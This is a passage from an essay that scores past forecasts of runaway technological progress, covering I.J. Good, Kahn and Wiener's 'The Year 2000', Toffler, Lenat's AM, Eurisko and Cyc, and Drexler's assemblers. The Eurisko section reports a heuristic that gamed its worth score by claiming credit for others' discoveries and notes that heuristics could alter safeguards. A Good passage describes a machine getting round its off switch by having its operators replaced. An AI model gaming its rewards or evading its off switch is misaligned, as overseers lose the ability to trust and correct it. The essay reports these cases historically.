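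Good added subassemblies, the smaller and more tightly connected groups of neurons left behind when an assembly tires and breaks up. They stay active for anything from a second to several minutes. The active subassemblies, the current assembly and sensory input together determine which assembly comes next. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, and the meaning of a statement lies in the subassemblies it leaves active.

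He illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. The digit 5 comes after 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, but it doesn't come after every 6, so the reciter's brain must keep some trace of the earlier digits. If each digit leaves several subassemblies that die out at different times, the ones still active show which digits came recently and how long ago, and together they can determine the next digit.

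Good also estimated how much of the cortex one word occupies. He borrowed the mathematics of punched-card catalogues, in which each index term has holes at random places and the cards carry the most information when half the places have holes. If a card must hold twenty terms and each uses a share q of the places, then (1 − q)^20 = 1/2, which makes q about 3.4 percent, or roughly a thirtieth. He took twenty from the parlour game Twenty Questions and admitted that the result was "not much better than a guess". To save computation, Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each fragment of text, which by coincidence is also about a thirtieth.

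Nobody built an intelligent machine from this theory. Today's networks select each word based on the words before it, as Good's assemblies do, but the leading designs use an exact record of the earlier text rather than fading remnants, and calculate how much each part of it matters.

The bigger gap was in how the network learns. Good proposed that a connection should have a small chance of becoming one step stronger whenever it helps to switch an artificial neuron on or off, and a small chance of weakening when idle. That rule depends only on what happens at a single neuron, not on whether the connection helped the whole network reach a right answer. Modern training uses backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts all their strengths accordingly. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and the subassembly theory contains no equivalent.

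The theory fared a little better as psychology. Neuroscientists still study cell assemblies. Good suggested that the brain replays the day's most interesting sequences during sleep to fix them in memory, an idea that anticipated recordings from sleeping rats published in 1994.

### Why the hardware came late

In 1964 the fastest computer, the CDC 6600, ran at ten million pulses per second. Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, reached 80 million. Good cited a plan for making microscopic electronic devices with electron beams, but that method never became an industry. Ordinary silicon chips reached a billion pulses per second in 2000, twenty years after his date.

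The cost of parallel hardware was a bigger obstacle than pulse rate. Training GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI language model that first persuaded many people that the approach would work, took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. A computer doing one operation per pulse, at Good's billion pulses per second, would have needed about ten million years, and a million such computers working together would have needed about ten years. Good was therefore right that the machine would have to be highly parallel, but in 1980 a single Cray-1 supercomputer cost about $8 million.

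Cheap parallel computing eventually came from chips that manufacturers developed for video game graphics. Between the Cray-1 and the AI chips of the early 2020s, the price of a given computing speed fell roughly a billionfold, partly because neural networks can use less precise numbers. A billionfold fall takes thirty halvings, or forty-five years at one halving every eighteen months.

Good's mistake about learning worsened his error about the date. He compared the machine with a working brain, counted neurons and connections, and noted that electronic parts would be about a million times faster. In 1962 he wondered whether this meant he had overestimated the cost. But he expected the machine to learn as a child does, from a modest amount of teaching, so his estimates left out the enormous amount of computing that training has required.

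At least one contemporary who favored designs like Good's judged the timing better. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that machines for language and pattern recognition might need to spread each function over many components, as the brain does. In 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he compared the few thousand cells of the largest simulated networks with the brain's billions. He called research on such networks important but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

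### From survival to extinction

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He had lived through a war that machines helped to win, was writing at the height of the nuclear arms race, and thought people needed something that could think better than they could.

Good never regarded the outcome as safe. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. In 1965 he called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many later quotations leave out. By 1970 he wanted an association to study the dangers, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained, in a passage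 that lukeprog quotes, why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and later replace them with robots. Vinge's complaint in *Technological Singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of the runaway is therefore a little unfair.

In 1998 Good received an award from the computer society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, and wrote an autobiographical note in the third person. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who published part of it. Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

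Barrat calls this a U-turn. Good had changed his view of the likely outcome, but the passage doesn't withdraw the explosion argument and, if anything, relies on it. His view changed most clearly on rivalry between countries. In 1962 he had imagined that the first two machines, one American and one Russian, would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which might even lead to world government. By 1998 he expected competition to stop anyone from holding back.

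### The marks

Good's forecast did not come true, since the twentieth century ended without an intelligence explosion. His claim that an explosion would follow if an ultraintelligent machine existed remains untested.

| Mark | Good, 1959–1970 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Partial: machines surpass people at many intellectual activities, but not at all of them |
| Date | Miss: no ultraintelligent machine by 1978, 2000 or 2004 |
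| Mechanism | Partial: right about large, parallel, language-using networks, wrong about the theory of the brain and how networks would learn |
| Loop | Miss for the twentieth century; open for what an ultraintelligent machine would do |
| Consequences | Miss for the twentieth century, when people still had to work and do their own science; open on survival or extinction |

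## How well did the forecasters of the late 1960s foresee the year 2000?

Good's forecast concerned whether a single machine would exist by 2000. His contemporaries Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not the Wiener of the automation debate) made many more predictions that can be checked. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) listed a hundred innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century, and projected population, income and work. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, and in 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, where Wiener was a colleague.

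The year 2000 was a fashionable subject. In his essay *The Year 2000 and All That*, the sociologist Robert Nisbet counted at least four books about it in twelve months and wrote of a growing "historical-prediction business".

### A future without surprises

Kahn and Wiener explained their method in an article for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that presented an American commission's early work on the subject. They started from thirteen long-term trends, including urbanisation, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and an "increasing tempo of change", and extended figures such as population and gross national product (GNP) to 2000. This gave them a "surprise-free" projection, the future that seemed less surprising than any other specific one, and they added eight variations on it.

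Kahn and Wiener pointed out that hardly anyone in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted the main events of the next 33 years, and they thought that a third of a century without big surprises would be very surprising. Their "surprise-free" projection left out nuclear war, although the host of Kahn's talk *The Year 2000* quoted him as saying that a risk of 1 in 50 a year would add up to an even chance of such a war by 2000. The projection also left out a Chinese economy growing by 10 percent a year, which is close to China's official growth rate for 1980 to 2000. It still included the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

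The "tempo of change" is the part of the forecast closest to a runaway. Kahn and Wiener expected social change in the richest societies to double every three to thirty years, but they did not say how to measure it. They projected exponential economic growth, with GNP per head rising by 1 to 10 percent a year depending on the country, and expected some of the thirteen trends to level off after 2000. Economic growth soon slowed. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, but by only about 1.4 percent a year from 1973 to 2001.

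### Richer, but still at work

| Projection for 2000 | Kahn and Wiener | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.4 billion | 6.2 billion |
| US population | 320 million | 282 million |
| US GNP, in 1965 dollars | Under $1.5 trillion to nearly $4 trillion | About $2.3 trillion |
| US GNP per head, in 1965 dollars | Under $5,000 to over $15,000 | About $8,100 |
| Yearly hours per US worker | 1,100 in a "leisure-oriented" society | A little over 1,800 |

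The actual output figures come from applying official growth rates to Kahn and Wiener's starting point of $3,560 a head in 1965. The result falls inside their range, but that range runs from 1 to 4.2 percent growth a year, so it would have been hard to miss. Their best estimate put total output close to the top of the range. With 320 million people, that means more than $10,000 a head, at least a quarter too high.

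Others were far more optimistic. Time's *The Futurists* reported an estimate that by 2000 even families in which nobody worked would have an income of $30,000 to $40,000 a year, in 1966 dollars. Most American families in 2000 had at least one earner, but the median family income was about $9,500 in the same dollars. The essay also quoted a forecaster who thought there would not be enough work to go around, but the share of Americans with jobs rose from about 40 percent when the essay appeared to nearly half in 2000.

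The figure of 1,100 hours a year comes from a schedule in the book with a 7.5-hour working day, a four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday. Kahn and Wiener offered it as a way a rich society might arrange its time. The French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber then presented much the same schedule in *The American Challenge* as what Americans would have within thirty years. Actual hours fell only from about 1,900 a year around 1970 to a little over 1,800 in 2000. Even German workers, who have the shortest hours in the OECD, average about 1,340, and many of them work part-time.

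By 2000, technology had advanced enough to allow much shorter working hours. Output per hour in American business nearly doubled between 1965 and 2000, so workers could have kept the living standard of 1965 by working about 1,000 hours a year. They took most of the gain as income instead, whether by choice or because employers offered few jobs with short hours.

The expectation of leisure predated Kahn's forecasts. Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, quotes the economist George Soule, who suggested in 1955 that a small minority of hard-working scientists, technologists and executives might one day hold power over a leisured majority. The hard-working minority did appear, and Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) cites a study in which highly educated men lost leisure. However, when researchers compared people's estimates of their weekly working hours with time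 diaries, those who claimed 75 hours or more had generally overestimated by about 25 hours.

### The hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's list runs from lasers and weather forecasting to programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. They thought most people would welcome the first 25 innovations and argue about the next 25, which included new ways of monitoring and controlling people. They included the other 50 partly to show how easy it was to compile such a list.

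In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each of the hundred forecasts separately on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 5 meant one that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and cheap missile defence.

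Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. A Bell Labs notice of the study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists them as infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. Computers and communication scored about 80 percent, and no other field scored above about 50 percent. Judging from the entries, that field appears to have supplied about a fifth of the list, which would put the success rate for all the other forecasts at around 36 percent.

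These percentages depend heavily on who judges the forecasts. Albright's eight judges disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had happened. They mostly agreed about satellite broadcasts, but not about the vague "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Richardson independently counted 27 hits and 22 partial hits among 135 forecasts. That number of forecasts matches the main list plus the book's two shorter lists, of 25 less likely and ten far-fetched innovations. Even if all 27 hits were on the main list, they would fall well short of Albright's 45.

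### How many did they expect to come true?

Whether 45 is a good score depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each item one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers two readings of that sentence. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. Or they may have agreed only that 90 to 95 were each highly probable, perhaps 65 to 90 percent, in which case they would have expected roughly 60 to 85 to happen.

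Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of the book's list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", or odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, which are probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, each item must have had a probability above 83 percent. The argument has a gap, because the second list could be less likely on the whole and still include a few items that were more likely than some on the main list.

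The Daedalus article also gives his reading some support, since it introduces the hundred items as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur". But "area" is vague, and better cooling of patients during surgery might count as innovation in hibernation even if no one could hibernate for months. Kahn and Wiener also denied in the book that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

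The forecasters were overconfident on both readings, because 45 is also well below 60. Nobody in 1967 asked a comparison group to put odds on the same hundred innovations, so it is impossible to say whether the forecasters did worse than other informed people of their time.

### Why computing did better

Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper before 1967, and continued to do so. Kahn and Wiener had noticed the earlier improvement. In the book, they rated a computer by its memory divided by the time it took to add two numbers, and reported that this measure had been rising tenfold every two or three years. At that rate, the measure would grow by a factor of between a hundred billion and ten quadrillion by 2000.

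The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, had about a megabyte of memory and could do up to three million operations a second. ASCI White, the fastest in 2000, had about six million times the memory and four million times the speed. Multiplying these gains gives a combined improvement of roughly 25 trillion times, which is well inside the forecast range, but only if all 8,192 of ASCI White's processors count as one machine.

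Each gain in computing also had many uses. Cheaper memory and circuits helped with automated banking, video recording, pocket phones and home computers, which are all separate entries on the list. One correct judgement about costs could therefore produce several hits, so the 80 percent is not evidence of twenty separate insights. The many uses also kept the trend going, because manufacturers could sell each improvement and spend the revenue on the next. Hibernation needed a biological discovery, and partial progress towards it would have had no buyers to fund further work.

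Some of the computing forecasts were also easy to make. Tens of thousands of computers were already in use in the United States in 1967, so their "pervasive business use" was fairly predictable. Albright's judges rated only whether an innovation had arrived, not how hard it had been to foresee.

A steady past trend did not guarantee a good forecast either. Airliners had become faster for decades, from about 200 miles an hour in the 1930s to about 600 with the first big jets, and the list includes giant supersonic ones. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but today's airliners are no faster than those of 1967. Flying faster than sound burned far more fuel per passenger and produced sonic booms that kept Concorde subsonic over land, whereas making a transistor smaller also made it cheaper and faster and let it use less power. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends,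 but this helps only if they can also judge which trends will last.

Even in computing, forecasters were better at predicting what machines would do than how people would own them. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the Daedalus commission, expected tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, all connected to giant central computers. In 2000, more than 50 million American homes had their own computer. Kahn and Wiener also listed the computer as "a general intellectual collaborator". No computer was one in 2000, though chatbots have arguably become one since 2022.

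Albright describes the falling costs as part of a "positive innovation loop", in which cheaper technology lets more people learn and contribute. The loop is real, but it did not produce runaway progress, because steady progress in chips required ever more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues found.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, which might explain many of their misses. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) tested whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Mullins took 769 forecasts from sixteen documents, published between 1964 and 2000, with forecasts of at least ten years. She verified the outcome of 435 and excluded twelve with extreme errors, leaving 423. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date.

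About a third of the ten-year forecasts (16 of 47) and of those for 11 to 20 years (42 of 124) succeeded, compared with 37 percent of those for longer periods (94 of 252). The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so accuracy did not clearly fall as the forecast period grew beyond ten years.

But the test is more lenient with longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be wrong by three years and still succeed, while one made in 1967 for 2000 can be wrong by ten. Equal success rates therefore mean larger errors in years for the longer forecasts. The comparison also mixes technology forecasts with forecasts about subjects such as population and the economy. In earlier work for the US Defense Department, Mullins had found that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Together, the two studies suggest that technology forecasts get worse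 up to about ten years ahead, with no clear sign that the success rate falls further after that.

The forecaster's method mattered more than how far ahead the forecaster looked. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded in 38 of 78 cases, and those based on expert opinion in 10 of 58. Kahn and Wiener used scenarios, and of the 32 forecasts from all parts of their book that Mullins could check, 12 were right.

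Nearly all the expert forecasts, including the vague ones of a central data store and "high-IQ machines", came from a survey that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran for RAND in 1964. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Of the survey's 61 forecasts that were checked, only 11 succeeded. A few forecasts seemed to describe things that already existed. For example, the panel predicted that by 1984 there would be a light rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

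The experts' forecasts succeeded 17 percent of the time, while Mullins calculates that random guesses would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. Her test shows only that the shortfall could be due to chance, so her conclusion that every method beats guessing is too generous to the experts. She also found that predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late, but she could calculate this only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. The comparison therefore leaves out any predicted event that never happened, and would leave out a predicted runaway that never happened.

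### Future Shock

*Future Shock* (1970), by the American journalist Alvin Toffler, was about the acceleration of change. Toffler argued that innovation moves in a loop, from an idea to its application to its spread through society, which produces new ideas, and that the loop was getting faster. He thought that by the end of the century millions of ordinary people would suffer from "future shock", the disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time. His anthology *The Futurists* (1972) reprinted a chapter of the book alongside work by Helmer and by Kahn and Wiener.

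Part of his evidence came from household appliances. Those introduced before 1920 had taken an average of 34 years to reach peak production, and those introduced between 1939 and 1959 had taken only eight. But any appliance from the second group that would take 34 years to peak had not yet peaked in the 1960s, so a study from that decade could not include it. The averages would therefore have shown some acceleration whatever the true pace.

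Later products do not show a steady acceleration. Television spread from 9 percent of American homes in 1950 to about 65 percent in 1955, while home computers took from 1984 to 2000 to go from 8 percent to 51 percent. Toffler also expected people to become more mobile, and noted that 36.6 million Americans, about 19 percent of the population, had moved house in the year to March 1968. That share fell to 16 percent in 2000 and about 8 percent in recent years. He was more accurate about "information overload", a phrase he helped to popularise, which is now a common complaint.

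### The marks

Neither book predicted infinite growth, so the loop mark here covers their claim that the pace of change would keep rising.

| Mark | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Toffler, 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partial: about 45 of the hundred innovations, with computing far ahead | Partial: more disposable goods and far more information |
| Date | Partial: many innovations arrived by 2000, but output fell short of the best estimate | Miss: no mass disorientation by 2000 |
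| Mechanism | Partial: falling costs drove computing, but few other fields had such a trend | Partial: new technology does help to produce ideas |
| Loop | Miss: growth in world output per person halved after 1973 | Miss: products did not keep spreading faster |
| Consequences | Partial: Americans became richer and moved into service jobs, but gained little leisure | Miss: Americans move house less than they did in 1970 |

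## What happened to the programs that were meant to improve themselves?

Toffler's loop of ideas ran through a whole society, so nobody could recreate and rerun it. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a graduate student at Stanford University, began building a much smaller loop inside a computer program. His programs AM and Eurisko were meant to learn by discovery. From 1984 he worked on Cyc, which was meant to learn mostly by reading once people had typed in enough common-sense knowledge.

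### Rules that make concepts

Lenat wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician, for his 1976 doctoral thesis. It had no particular problem to solve. He gave it 115 basic concepts about sets (collections of objects) and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for what a mathematician might try next. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes some of these rules. One was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to try a more general version if there were few examples. Others were to reverse an interesting operation or look for extreme cases.

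By applying its rules repeatedly, AM got from sets to numbers, and from combining sets to addition and then multiplication. Reversing multiplication produced divisors. Searching for extreme cases then led it to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, though it had no way to prove anything.

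At first, 62.5 percent of AM's new concepts were worthwhile. After about 200 discoveries, the share fell below 10 percent, and AM was defining concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets worked poorly for numbers. He added some better rules by hand, which raised the share slightly, and then decided that the program should find its own rules.

Lenat's program AM caused a stir among AI researchers. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase recalls that it seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's published account did not match what his code did, so AM's results may owe more to Lenat than his thesis suggests.

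### Rules that change rules

Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976. It stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic could modify another. For example, one rule was to generalise anything that had often worked. Eurisko applied this rule to a successful heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or" in the heuristic's conditions for use. Eurisko then considered the new version more often, but it wasn't useful any more often, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them out, and kept the one that forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

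Lenat had expected this step to be straightforward, but for several years the results were terrible. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes the difficulty to representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) had already given the same diagnosis, with examples. AM edited short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp rather than working directly on mathematical ideas. For example, its test for a set of sets checked whether something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" turns this into a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Because Lisp grew out of mathematics, small changes to short Lisp programs often produce good mathematics.

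Heuristics have no such connection with Lisp. Some ran to more than a page of code, and small changes usually broke them. To fix this, Lenat divided each heuristic into many short parts with fixed purposes, such as "what to print at the end". The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and Eurisko's changes began to produce useful heuristics. It also defined about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat had done most of the redesign himself, which suggests that the program still depended on a person for the hardest improvement.

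The diagnosis is plausible, though nobody tested it properly. Lenat admitted that his explanation was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for success from the same runs he was using them to explain. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because no follow-up studies had established why it first succeeded and then failed. Lenat did not publish Eurisko's code, and enthusiasts found a copy in an archive of old Stanford files only after his death.

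### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, with about 50 design choices for each ship, and then fought one another. The battles needed little skill, so the design of the fleet usually decided the winner. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks, and Eurisko then worked in a cycle:

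1. It started from a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, which Lenat supplied, and changed the design, at first randomly.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets and listed the differences between the winner and the loser.
3. It wrote several possible design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner.
4. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others.
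5. The rules that did best guided the next changes.

After 1,300 hours of computing and some 10,000 battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its opponents at the 1981 national championship brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent five in the first exchange of fire, which left 81 ships against 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. Eurisko won the tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before.

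The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Eurisko won again, this time with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been long enough in the first year, but that some of the general heuristics from 1981 still applied, such as choosing a design that is nearly, but not quite, the most extreme. This is the best evidence that Eurisko had a working feedback loop, since its earlier output made its later work faster. However, Lenat also had another year's experience by then, and nobody measured how much that helped. The organisers said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

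Eurisko had found something people had missed. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about twenty giant ships were best. But many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, the first hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. A trick like this wins tournaments but is useless for designing real ships or improving Eurisko.

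Eurisko had mixed results in other fields. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and found about 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to mathematics. In chip design, it produced a compact device that carries out two logical operations at once, after using about ten times as much computing as it had for the Traveller fleets. Lenat thought that programs like Eurisko did best in little-explored fields, where useful discoveries were still easy to find. That would also explain why its gains in any one field ran out.

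### Who judged the improvements?

A program that changes itself needs some way to tell which changes are improvements. Eurisko gave each heuristic a score for its worth, up to 1,000, and used the higher-scoring ones more. One of the first heuristics it wrote soon reached 999. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers and so shared the credit. AI researchers now call this reward hacking. Eurisko's heuristics could alter any of its code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually put part of the program where they could not change it. This kept the way Eurisko judged changes fixed, but it also meant Eurisko could not improve it.

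Lenat did much of the judging himself. He left Eurisko running overnight, and each morning he deleted the heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he mainly caught errors that would otherwise have wasted huge amounts of computing time. The split is his impression, as he did not run Eurisko without the morning checks for comparison.

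This checking mattered because an automatic filter works less well when good ideas are rare. Suppose a filter keeps every good idea and rejects 90 percent of the bad ones. At AM's early success rate of 62.5 percent, about 94 percent of the ideas that pass are good. At a success rate of 10 percent, only about 53 percent are. If the bad ideas then help to generate the next batch, the program gets worse unless the filter improves or a person steps in. But human checking also limits the speed of the loop, because a computer a hundred times faster would have given Lenat a hundred times as many heuristics to read each morning.

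Lenat also found that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. By the same reasoning, testing a rule for writing better heuristics could take a hundred times as much effort, so the changes most likely to speed up self-improvement were the slowest to test.

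Traveller avoided part of this problem because simulated battles showed which fleet was better. Few other subjects had a similar test. Lenat's report *The Nature of Heuristics* (1981) names mathematics, programming and games as the fields a program could observe most easily, because everything in them can happen inside the machine. A program might propose an experiment in molecular biology, but it could not carry it out. A simulator also contains only what people have put into it. Lenat pointed out that a discovery program with a simulator based on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

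Eurisko could also modify its own code, which is the closest it came to Good's machine that designs a better machine. It had some success with small changes. It learned to replace a slow equality test with a faster, stricter one, which exposed a bug in Lisp itself that programmers then fixed. Most such replacements were useless or harmful, though, and its attempts to rewrite the code that controlled its own work always produced bugs.

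### Cyc and the plan to learn by reading

In 1984 Lenat moved to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas, to build Cyc. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to spend "the coming decade" building a large store of facts and rules, including ones too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. They wrote that machine learning and automatic programming had failed to scale up because the programs had too little knowledge of the world. Only a year earlier, Lenat and Brown had instead identified representation as the main problem, which would mean that Eurisko needed better ways of writing down its heuristics rather than millions of facts.

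Cyc's feedback loop depended on the idea that a system learns more easily the more knowledge it already contains. Staff could add an entry by copying a similar one and changing the details that differed, and a larger store was more likely to contain a close match. Cyc was later meant to make some of these changes itself by analogy. If it had an entry comparing medicine to warfare, with bacteria as the enemy and drugs as weapons, and a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an army from within, it could propose a medical version of the rule. A person would still have to decide whether the medical version was true.

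The paper also shows why Cyc could not start by reading. An encyclopedia article described grebes, a kind of water bird, as having small wings. Lenat and colleagues list six things this could mean, including that the wings are short in centimetres or smaller than other water birds' wings. The intended meaning was that grebes have small wings for their body size, compared with typical water birds. Choosing the right meaning takes the kind of background knowledge Cyc was supposed to get from reading, so people had to enter it first.

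The original plan for Cyc had three stages of about ten years, each needing 200 to 1,000 person-years of work. Staff would enter knowledge by hand, then Cyc would learn by reading and conversation, and finally it would make its own discoveries. Counting from 1984, the second stage was due to begin in the mid-1990s and the third about ten years later.

Cyc had paying customers, but it never reached the point of learning mostly by reading. In the mid-1990s the project moved to a new company, Cycorp, where people kept entering knowledge by hand. In 2005 its researchers reported early experiments in which Cyc searched the web for facts it lacked, and they still described automatic learning as a long-term goal. By the time Lenat died in August 2023, Cyc contained about 30 million statements and had taken some $200 million and 2,000 person-years, at least twice the work planned for the first stage.

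Human judgement was again the bottleneck. Cyc reasons by combining statements, so errors accumulate. If each statement has a 99 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on fifty statements has only about a 60 percent chance that all of them are right. Cyc therefore needed very reliable statements, but it still lacked the knowledge to check new ones without help.

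Language models have since learned from text without any hand-entered store of common sense. Each word they predict is checked against the text, so nobody has to approve each fact. This is strong evidence against the claim that common sense had to come first, though the models also make confident mistakes of a kind Cyc was designed to avoid. In his last paper, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus and published a few weeks before his death, Lenat proposed using language models to suggest new statements for Cyc, and using Cyc to check the models' answers.

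### The marks

AM could not change its own heuristics, so it is not scored separately. Lenat's 1983 paper gives no dated forecast for Eurisko, so Cyc is the only one of his programs that can be scored on timing.

| Mark | Eurisko, 1976–1983 | Cyc, from 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partial: it found useful heuristics, but no powerful ones in mathematics | Hit: programs now learn mostly by reading, though Cyc is not one of them |
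| Date | None given | Miss: no crossover in the mid-1990s, or by 2023 |
| Mechanism | Partial: rules did improve rules, after Lenat had redesigned how the program stored them | Miss: language models learned from text without hand-entered common sense |
| Loop | Partial: heuristics from 1981 helped in 1982, but progress still depended on Lenat | Miss: a larger store did not free Cyc from human entry and checking |
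| Consequences | None claimed | Miss: Cyc found customers but did not become the common-sense base for other software |

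## Why have Drexler's molecular assemblers not been built?

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, was an early admirer of Lenat's Eurisko and cited it in 1986 as a sign that computers would soon design machines by themselves. He was mainly interested in how to make those machines. In the book he later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he proposed the molecular assembler, a programmable device that builds objects by placing molecules precisely. Assemblers could build more assemblers, so one working device would be enough to start a new kind of industry. Nobody has built one, and people who have followed the subject for decades still disagree about whether the obstacle is physics, money or politics.

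### From proteins to assemblers

Drexler published the idea in 1981 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He started from living cells, which already build with molecular machines. A ribosome joins amino acids into a chain in the order set by genetic instructions, and the chain folds into a protein. Its folded shape determines what the protein does, and biochemists in 1981 could not predict that shape. Drexler argued that engineers had an easier problem because they did not have to work with the chains that evolution produced and could search an enormous number of possible chains for one that folds predictably.

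Designed proteins would then fit together into simple machines that hold reactive molecules where they should bond. This is positional assembly, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random. The protein machines would build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, including assemblers that could build more assemblers. According to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, Drexler claimed in his 1986 book that assemblers would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern".

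Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), covered fewer materials in far more detail and replaced the single assembler with a factory about the size of a desktop machine, partly for speed. Drexler had calculated in 1986 that a sheet of tiny arms, each placing a million atoms a second, would take an hour to build up the thickness of a sheet of paper and more than a year to build a slab a metre thick. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes convergent assembly, which the factory uses to avoid this delay. The smallest machines make blocks, larger machines join the blocks into bigger ones, and so on. If each stage joins a thousand pieces, ten stages are enough to get from molecules to a car.

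### Sixty-eight billion copies in ten hours

The assembler of 1986 is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A tape made of bumpy molecules holds the instructions, and conveyors bring in the raw material. Freitas and Merkle reprint the book's estimate of how fast such a machine could copy itself, which goes as follows:

1. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, so an arm should be able to place a million atoms a second.
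2. Each arm needs about a million atoms and a simple computer needs 100 million. The whole machine comes to less than 150 million, which Drexler rounds up to a billion to be safe.
3. At a million atoms a second, a billion atoms take 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.
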